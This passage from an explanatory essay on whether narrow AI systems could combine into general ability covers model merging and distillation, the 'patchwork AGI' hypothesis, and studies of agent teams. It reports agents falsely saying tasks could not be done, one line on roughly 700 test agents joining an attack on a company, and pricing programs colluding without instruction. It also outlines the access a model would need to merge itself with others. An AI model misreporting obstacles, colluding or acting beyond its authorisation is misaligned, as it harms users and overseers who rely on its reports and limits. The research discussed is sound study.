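where each *D* measures the gap between the student's probabilities and one teacher's, and each *w* is the importance that the developers give to that teacher. The mathematics teacher guides the student on mathematics problems, the programming teacher on programs, and so on.

Suppose only two words could come next. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. For each word, you divide the student's probability by the teacher's, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the student's probability. The gap is the sum of the results, 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the gap falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

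### How much survives

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Peking University and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, compare these methods most directly in *MOPD*. They began with a version of Qwen3-30B, a general model, and trained three specialists from it: one for competition mathematics, one for following detailed instructions and one for repairing software. Then they tried to combine all three skills in one model. They also trained single models without using the specialists. The mathematics and instruction scores below are averages of two tests each.

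| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Share of specialists' gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Adding their changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Copying their finished answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
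| Training one model on each subject in turn | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Training one model on all subjects at once | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |

Averaging the three specialists did poorly because it is the same as setting *λ* to one third in the merging formula, which shrinks a change that only one specialist made to a third of its size. Distillation lost only about one point in each subject.

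The last row is the most relevant to whether specialists are needed at all. Training a single model on everything from the start kept 88% of the gains, only six points less than distillation. On the software test, the difference was eight problems out of 500. Ma and colleagues developed this distillation method, so an independent test would be useful. They also say it needs far fewer training examples than joint training, with about 25,000 to 30,000 for instructions and software, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 per subject. But that leaves out the 150,000 to 175,000 examples used to train each specialist.

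Xiaomi then used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student scored up to 1.8 points higher than its teachers on five of seven tests. It scored 2.2 points lower on a test of following instructions and 0.8 points lower on a software test.

On-policy distillation has a similar common-base requirement. Ma's group replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a larger model that was better at mathematics but had not come from the same starting model. The student's score on one mathematics test fell from 54.5% to 51.6%, and in another variant of the training it fell to 0.4%. The stronger teacher gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the training penalized much of the student's output but gave it little useful guidance.

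There are ways around this. A student can still learn from finished text written by an unrelated model, and Ma's own starting model had learned partly from text by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called Δ-MOPD, which compares each teacher with the model it started from and passes on only the difference. This is similar to weight merging, but it adds changes in the models' predictions rather than in their weights.

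Distillation can also restore skills that a model has lost. When Ma and colleagues trained one model on each subject in turn, it got worse at mathematics while learning to repair software. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how the developers of GLM-5 ended its training with distillation in which the specialists were copies of the model saved at earlier stages, and interprets this as a way of preserving the model's earlier abilities.

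As of September 2026, *MOPD-Router* (2026) listed five models whose developers had distilled several teachers into one student: MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. Combining specialists is thus a normal part of building a general model, which one would not infer from GPT-4 replacing BloombergGPT. Unlike BloombergGPT or AlphaFold, however, each of these specialists begins as a copy of a model that can already write, reason and program to some degree, and exists mainly to teach its successor. Because developers split one general model into specialists and then recombine them, the method provides little evidence about whether systems that began as narrow would ever combine.

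### Experts that were never separate

In *DeepSeek-V4*, "expert" can mean either a whole model that DeepSeek trained in one subject, such as the teachers above, or one of the small networks inside a mixture-of-experts model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, has 61 layers, each with 384 of these small networks, or experts, plus one that processes every token. In each layer, a router usually compares the token's vector with every expert and picks the best six. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches. For example, if a layer had four experts and picked two, scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 would select the first and third. Their weights might be 0.75 and 0.25, which keep the ratio between the scores and add up to 1. The first three layers assign tokens by a fixed rule instead of comparing them with the experts.

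This design lets a very large model run with less computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

The router does much the same job as the matching system that Drexler proposed for his services, and he cited an early network of this type as evidence for dividing labour. But an expert takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and outputs another list that means nothing outside that network, so nobody could ask for its work as a service. Each token also passes through six selected experts in every layer, or 366 in all. No single expert translates the letter from Brno, even if some are more active when the text is in Czech.

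The experts were never separate systems either. DeepSeek trained them together, along with the rest of the network, on 33 trillion tokens. During training, it adjusted the router to stop a few experts from getting most of the work, and Zhipu did the same for GLM-4.5. The way work is divided among the experts therefore partly reflects the need to use all of them. A developer could instead combine existing specialists by putting separately trained networks into one model and then training a router to choose among them.

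### What a model would need to do this itself

In all of these cases, people decided to combine the models because they wanted a cheaper or broader product. Sakana AI could reuse training that others had paid for, including more than 10,000 hours of processor time for the Japanese model. People chose the models, the test and the purpose, and the evolutionary algorithm then set six numbers. Ma and colleagues say that training specialists first lets separate teams work at the same time, each with its own methods, and that a failed training run then sets back only one subject.

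DeepSeek-V4 is a small example of a general model absorbing narrow ones to save money. A chatbot has to do minor jobs such as deciding whether to search the web and giving a conversation a title. Developers usually gave these jobs to a separate small model, which had to process the whole conversation again. DeepSeek trained the main model to do them when special markers appear in its input. The main model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation, and the company has one less model to maintain. Belcak and colleagues recommend the opposite, moving routine work from large models to small ones, also to save money.

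To merge with another model, a model would need much more than the ability to communicate with it. Merging weights would require access to both models' weight files, and the two models would need the same design and usually the same base model. The files are available for models whose developers publish their weights. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 candidates on the website Hugging Face for merging with their own language models, but adding the best one for each task raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6. Merging with standard settings takes little computing but can give very poor results, such as the 4.4% score in Sakana AI's tests. To search for good settings as Sakana AI did, the model would need test problems with known answers and enough computing to attempt about a million of them.

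Distillation requires less access to the other model but more computing. In the simplest version, a model would need only the other model's written answers, which it could get through ordinary customer access. On-policy distillation also requires the other model's probabilities for each word, which usually means running that model directly. Both versions require the hardware and permission to train a new set of weights.

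An ordinary chatbot has none of this access, because it can only produce text in response to requests. A programming agent that a company allowed to run its training systems could have nearly all of it, and the software for merging is free. But merging would at first produce only a new file on a disk. The original models would keep running unchanged until somebody, or a system with the authority to do so, redirected their users' requests to the merged model.

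## Networks of agents: the patchwork hypothesis and tests of teams against single models

Narrow systems could also stay separate and produce general ability by dividing up the work well enough. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear this way, as an ability of a network of agents rather than of any single agent. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It builds on Drexler's account of AI services but gives the systems more initiative, since the agents would find each other, hand over tasks and sometimes pay for each other's skills.

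Tomašev and colleagues think this is plausible enough to plan for. Most safety methods assume that one developer builds one powerful model and can test it before release. A network that many companies built piece by piece might become an AGI without anyone noticing.

The network could work like a research institute, which plans its work collectively and assigns the parts, or like a financial market, which has no such plan. In a market, traders who each know a little buy and sell for their own reasons, and prices combine what the traders know.

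### A financial report by four agents

In the group's main example, someone wants a financial analysis. Agent A, the orchestrator, delegates the search for market news and companies' official filings to Agent B, which can use a search engine. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from those figures and the market news. Agent A then summarises the results. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the four agents together can do financial analysis although none of them can do it alone.

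But B and D differ from the others mainly in their tools. A single language model with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could attempt the whole report. The example supports the hypothesis only if something harder to share than a tool separates the abilities. That could be specialised training, as with AlphaFold, or private data that the owner won't release. It could also be the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once (its context window), since several years of filings may not fit.

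Tomašev and colleagues also point to scaffolding, the ordinary program around a model that decides which steps the model takes and when it uses a tool. Scaffolding that makes an agent work like an accountant may make it better at accounting and worse at other jobs. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore have different strengths.

### What the network would need

Agents can't combine complementary skills unless they can exchange requests. A common protocol lets each system reach all the others through a single interface. Without it, engineers have to connect each pair of systems separately, and 100 systems have 4,950 possible pairs.

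Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents with tools and data. The owner of a tool publishes its name, what it does and what inputs it needs. An agent reads this description and, if the tool looks useful, sends a request in the right format and gets a result. The chess player's route planner could join a network this way without becoming an agent or changing how it plans.

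Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work to other agents. Each agent publishes a short profile that lists its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, answer its questions along the way and collect the result. Neither has to reveal its internal workings. The chess player's travel agent could ask the organisers' agent in Brno when registration closes, even if different companies had built them.

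Something also has to match tasks with agents. An orchestrator can do this, or agents can buy skills from each other in a market or ask each other for help. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might change suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. The necessary skills could already be there, and the new orchestrator would find combinations the old one had missed.

The last condition is low transaction costs. Suppose an agent can do a subtask itself for 10 cents, and a specialist charges 4. If finding, instructing and checking the specialist costs another 8 cents, the agent should do the job itself. If shared protocols cut that cost to 1 cent, hiring the specialist saves half the money. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while these costs are high, and think it could become dense very quickly if standards bring the costs close to zero. They add that adoption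 may start slowly, since electricity and computers at first lowered measured productivity while companies reorganised around them.

However, agents don't always use the connections they have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had private files and tools, none could finish the job alone, and a directory listed the others. Whether an agent contacted anyone depended mostly on how the task was worded. Agents usually asked for a missing document if the instructions named the colleague who had it, but otherwise they often asked nobody. One agent working on an antitrust case described an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent in the directory had it.

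As a software team of agents grew, new members often disrupted a division of work that had been going well. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so outdated models don't explain the problem. Making agents easy to connect may be necessary for a dense network, but these results suggest that it won't produce one unless agents also learn when to ask for help.

### Signs that a patchwork AGI has emerged

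A developer can test a single model before launch, but a network of agents may have no owner and no launch date. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking what groups of agents can do. The main sign of general intelligence would be that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, in a wide enough range of fields. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often a new combination of agents produces a new ability. They could also look for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores".

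The main sign, that no member can do a task alone, is harder to check than it sounds because the test has to give each member the same tools and amount of computing as the whole network. Otherwise it may only show that four agents have more tools and computing than one. Heavy traffic between agents is weaker evidence, because a system that processes a large company's payroll might produce it too.

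Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents hired people for narrow or physical tasks but set the goals and coordinated the work themselves. They also accept that the network's abilities may increase gradually, with no clear moment when it becomes an AGI.

### How far single agents have come

The hypothesis assumes that no single agent comes close to having the full range of human cognitive skills. One reason Tomašev and colleagues give is that agents can't complete long tasks. They put most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours. This measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long its tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time.

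The three-hour figure is out of date for the best models. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. This estimate removes much of the support that time horizons gave the hypothesis. But it doesn't show that the model is general, because an agent that can handle programming tasks of that length may still fail at short tasks in other fields.

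Better single models make it less likely that a network will reach AGI first. A network's advantage is the set of tasks it can do that its best member can't, and each improvement in that member may shrink the set. People might still use a network of specialists after one model can do everything, because the network costs less, but it would not be the first AGI.

Better models could also make better team members. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this on questions that require several linked facts, running successive versions of Google's Gemini both as a single agent and as a team that worked in sequence. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, stronger versions improved both arrangements, but the single agent stayed level with the team or slightly ahead, so better members didn't make a team more worthwhile on this kind of question.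 A team might still be useful on much longer or harder work, where even the best single agent usually fails.

### Where teams help and where they get in the way

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned subtasks and reviewed the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but let the other agents have some direct contact. Every arrangement had the same tools.

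The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 63 |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 35 |
| Routine office work | 63 | 62 | 66 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 35 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |

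In finance, the centralised team scored 81% higher than the single agent. The work resembled DeepMind's example and was easy to divide. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

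In Minecraft, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the right places and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so assigning agents to those two jobs was pointless. The agents spent their budget on messages about a task that needed only a few steps, each dependent on the one before.

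Across all the tasks and all four kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The exact threshold is doubtful, because the statistical effect behind it was no longer significant when they allowed for similarities between results from the same set of tasks. Also, a decentralised team did slightly better on office work than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

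A simple model of discussion in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a plausible reason for some such threshold, though. In the model, each round corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Suppose a round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. Agents that start out 50% correct improve to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. Agents that start at 80% fall to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. The break-even accuracy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. Stronger agents have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. The threshold would rise if stronger agents were also harder to talk out of a right answer.

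It is unclear how equal the comparison was. Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents the same computing budget, but also report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Extra computing may therefore explain part of the teams' gain in finance, but it can't explain their losses in Minecraft. The results for software and command-line work are less certain than the others because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each type.

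### How large a team can get

Adding agents helps only up to a point. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and worse with more. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and their fitted trend predicts about 157 for a team of ten. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large team has little of it left for its own part of the task.

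*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar limits for teams made of copies of one model. Teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, consistently failed to gain from extra members. Teams of larger models gained at first, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once they passed their best size. Oversized teams lost less accuracy on tasks that mainly required knowledge.

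Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic about size. They suggest that a coordinating agent could deal with every participant directly, so a network wouldn't need the layers of management that slow down human organisations. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes an obstacle to this, which is that a coordinator's context window limits how much it can read from the other agents. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, the coordinator can read at most 100 reports at once. A network of 10,000 agents would need another layer of 100 coordinators to summarise the reports, and details would get lost in the summaries, as they do in a large company. Larger context windows or shorter messages would raise the limit.

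### Extra computation

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports one of the largest gains from using a team. When a user asks a research question, a lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search the web at the same time. Each subagent has its own context window and sends back a summary of its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further, and a separate agent adds citations at the end.

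A team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own research test. For instance, the team correctly identified the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. It didn't report how a single agent would do with as many tokens as the team, so the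 90.2% combines the benefits of the team and the extra computing.

The design still limits how much each agent has to keep in its context window, which a larger budget for one agent might not do. A single agent that searches for hundreds of names fills its window with old search results, while each subagent handles only its own part. Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. But Anthropic considered teams a poor fit for most programming, where fewer parts of the work can be done at the same time.

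Tran and Kiela held computation equal by giving single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens, which a team had to divide among its members. They tested four models and five kinds of team, including teams that debated and teams with assigned roles. The scores below are averages over all the models and two sets of questions.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
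|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 38.7% |

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat every kind of team, but with 10,000 the best teams almost matched it. Most teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but that is too few for either to do much useful reasoning. The questions involved only text and no tools, so the results don't apply directly to web research.

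Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. The chess player's route planner, for example, can't allow for a registration deadline that the translator left out of its message.

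The theorem assumes an ideal reader that uses all the text it is given. Real models miss details in long or confusing texts, so a team may do better by filtering the material in stages. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the text with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the text, but the team that worked in sequence was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences instead didn't give the team an advantage.

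The team and the single agent also made different mistakes. When only the team was right, it had usually considered more possibilities than the single agent. When only the single agent was right, the team had often strayed from the question, and sometimes it had found the right answer and then abandoned it. These patterns suggest that teams are more useful for searching widely than for following a precise chain of reasoning.

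### Copies that vote

A team of identical models may do well simply because it has several chances to answer. Asking one model the question five times and taking the most common answer gives the same benefit without any communication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine earlier studies to see how much of teams' apparent advantage this explains. Teams had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times.

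In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, using five agents' answers instead of one improved accuracy, but having the agents debate lost some of that gain. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote on the five agents' initial answers would have been right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after they debated.

The debate was also much more expensive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single answers that would cost as much as a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds:

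*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

*r* is the answer's share of the total tokens in one prompt and answer. The first term counts the answers that the agents write, and the second accounts for the tokens they use to read each other's answers. If prompts and answers are equally long, *r* is 0.5, and a debate among five agents over two rounds uses as many tokens as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 single answers. A vote among five would use a quarter as many.

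Voting works when there is one correct answer that several attempts can agree on. It doesn't work for a task like writing a financial report, because five attempts would produce five different reports and no majority. Voting also can't correct an error that all the copies tend to make.

### Errors at the hand-offs

Even reliable agents can form an unreliable chain. If a job requires all ten of its hand-offs to succeed, and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With twenty hand-offs, the figure falls to about 36%. For a job with ten hand-offs to succeed 95% of the time, each hand-off has to be about 99.5% reliable.

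Stronger models allow longer steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point in its work. If its 50% time horizon is three hours, it is 95% reliable only on jobs of up to about 13 minutes. If its horizon is 16 hours, it is 95% reliable on jobs of up to about 71 minutes. A chain of ten 71-minute jobs would cover nearly 12 hours of work and succeed 60% of the time.

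But under the same assumption, a single agent with the 16-hour horizon would also complete the 12 hours of work 60% of the time. Dividing a job among copies of a model doesn't make success more likely, and makes it less likely if the hand-offs lose information. A chain becomes more reliable only if a specialist does its step better than the general model would, or if the work is checked between steps. For example, if a check catches four out of five errors and the agent retries once after each caught error, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and all ten succeed 89% of the time.

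Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. In one of their examples, an agent said it had no access to the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. When an agent wrongly said that something couldn't be done, the others tended to accept this and stop trying. Lead agents also often submitted their work before other agents had replied, and this happened more in larger teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the protocol includes checks.

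Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator reviews the centralised teams' work. These figures measure extra work in the agents' records, not extra failures. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the amplification figures on their own didn't significantly predict success. An orchestrator's review is probably useful, but the figures greatly overstate how much more often an unsupervised team fails.

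In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues closely studied 150 records from teams of agents and identified 14 kinds of failure. They then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems. They sorted the failures into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises. Some came from the system's design, as when agents ignored their assigned role or had no rule for when to stop. Others happened between agents, as when one ignored what another had told it. The rest came from missing or mistaken checks. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which appears to use an earlier version of the study, the three groups made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures.

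Cemri's group thought that better models alone wouldn't solve these problems. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare such teams with organisations of capable people that fail because of their structure. Shekkizhar's later results support this view on checking, since the agents ran on much newer models and still accepted what they were told. Mistakes in design may be easier to fix. Anthropic's early system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and two subagents once did the same research on supply chains. Giving the lead agent more precise instructions helped with both problems.

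### Teams of specialists remain largely untested

Most of these experiments used copies of a general model, or models from the same family, with different instructions. They show what happens when general models divide up work, but the patchwork hypothesis depends on members with different skills. Kim and colleagues left teams of models with specialised training to future research.

Some teams in the web research tests mixed stronger and weaker models. On average, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. In centralised teams, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for teams of only strong models. This counts somewhat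 against the view, held by Ngo and later Drexler, that coordination is the part that needs broad understanding. But the result comes from one kind of task, and finding web pages may not need much coordination.

A role that consists only of instructions doesn't need a separate agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a team's roles into a library of skills for one agent, which then performs about as well as the team while using far fewer tokens. This works until the library gets too large for the agent to choose skills well, which is a worse problem when the skills are similar. Grouping the skills and having the agent choose a group first lets it handle a larger library.

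Private information is a better reason to keep agents separate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same evidence, discussion can't add information about the answer, although it may help the agents use what they have. Agents with different evidence can learn from each other, and sometimes their evidence reveals something about the answer only when all of them share it. Suppose three agents each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. They can't do better than guess until all three share their results.

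In practice, agents may fail to use this advantage. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for multiple-choice questions among several agents, debate scored higher than a vote that used less computation, but still below random guessing. The test used one open-weight model, so stronger models might do better.

Specialised tools provide clearer evidence that different skills can add up, as when the Virtual Lab's agents relied on AlphaFold. A network could gain many abilities this way, with general models choosing which specialised tools to use, but much of its generality would then come from models that were already general.

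## Systems that coordinated without being told to

The teams in the previous section were built to cooperate, but other AI systems have coordinated without being asked to. In simulated markets, programs that only choose prices have learned to keep them high together. In July 2026, about 700 general agents that OpenAI was testing joined in an attack on another company.

### Two programs that kept prices high

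Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two learning programs in a simulated market. Each program set the price for one of two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. In every round, the programs simultaneously chose from 15 prices, and each then received both prices and its own firm's profit. They couldn't exchange messages, started with no information about the market, and adjusted their choices only to raise their own firm's profit.

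The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. The table has a row for each pair of prices that the firms might have charged in the last round (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each price the program could charge next, so it has 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates how much profit will follow from that choice, now and later. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

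Here *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* sets how much the next round counts compared with this one. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95, the old estimate is 10, the profit is 1 and the best estimate in the next row is 10. The new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 9.5), or 10.075. The program picks prices at random at first and increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

If the two firms had competed fully, each would have charged about 1.47, but the programs nearly always settled on a higher price. Calvano and colleagues measured the difference as a profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn what they would under competition and 100% if they earn as much as a single company that owned both. Across 10,000 combinations of settings for how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the version they studied most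 closely, it was 85%.

### Why undercutting may not pay

A small game shows how two selfish sellers can keep prices high. Suppose you and a rival seller each choose a high or a low price every day. The table gives your profit for each day.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| You charge high | 10 | 2 |
| You charge low | 14 | 6 |

If the game lasts one day, charging the low price earns you more whatever your rival does. The same is true for your rival, so you both charge the low price and earn 6, although you could both have earned 10.

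If the game continues, your rival can respond to what you did yesterday. Suppose that after any price cut, both of you charge the low price for two days and then return to the high one. Undercutting earns you an extra 4 today and costs you 4 on each of the next two days. If each day's profit counts for 95% as much as the previous day's, those losses are worth 3.8 and 3.61, or 7.41 in total, so undercutting leaves you 3.41 worse off. If the low prices lasted only one day, undercutting would leave you 0.2 better off. The arrangement also fails if you care too little about the future. If tomorrow counts for 35% as much as today, the two days of low prices cost you only 1.89, and undercutting pays.

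The programs' behaviour fitted this logic. When Calvano and colleagues reduced *δ* to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, since the exact competitive price wasn't among the 15 prices the programs could choose. Programs that kept no record of past prices, and so couldn't respond to a price cut, also ended up charging close to the competitive price.

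Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in response. The program that had made the cut also kept its price low, and the two returned to their old prices within about five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the future profits of the firm that made it, typically by 3 to 4%.

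High prices alone would have been weaker evidence. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory and no regard for the future restricted output even more than programs that had both. The programs without memory can't have been deterring each other, so they had probably failed to learn what was most profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, which a system of punishments and rewards sustains, and "spurious" collusion, in which the programs fail to find a profitable price cut.

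In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) argue that Calvano's famous result is closer to spurious collusion. They rebuilt Calvano's market and got the same high prices and the same pattern after a forced price cut. They then switched off learning, tested the trained programs, and concluded that the programs' response deters only a price cut that a profit-maximising program would never choose. In their view, prices stay high because the programs never try a more profitable cut.

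This is hard to reconcile with one of Calvano and colleagues' own checks. They calculated each finished program's best possible strategy against its rival's. In about half of the sessions, both programs were already using that strategy at the prices they had settled on, and on average they gave up only about 0.2% of the available profit. So it remains unclear how much the programs were missing. In both studies, however, the programs settled on high prices without any message or instruction to do so.

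### Slow learning and simple markets

With mid-range settings, Calvano's programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take about eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes Q-learning as too slow to learn in a real market.

Calvano and colleagues reply that the programs begin to raise profits long before they settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the value of advance training by separating trained programs and pairing each with a new rival. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Advance training therefore helps a program learn to collude with a new rival faster, but doesn't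 let it collude fully from the start.

Critics also doubt whether firms use programs like these. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing, and cites a study in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. But *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites evidence that some companies use such methods. Firms rarely publish how their pricing software works, so outsiders cannot easily tell how widely these programs are used.

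The simulated market was also very simple. Calvano and colleagues made it harder in various ways:

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two firms, with large random changes in demand | 70% |
| An extra firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

No single complication removed the effect, but Calvano and colleagues tested them one at a time, and a real market has most of them at once. The extra firm weakened the effect most, making punishments mild and undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases. The programs in all of these tests also used the same learning method, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that coordination may be harder between programs of different kinds.

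### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied these stations in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations that had competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

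Collusion would produce that pattern. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations with no competitor, or with a rival that still set prices by hand, should have gained too. But Assad and her co-authors observed only prices, so they couldn't watch one program respond to another as Calvano could. Two neighbouring stations may also have bought the same product, and its supplier's design could then explain what looks like two programs learning to coordinate.

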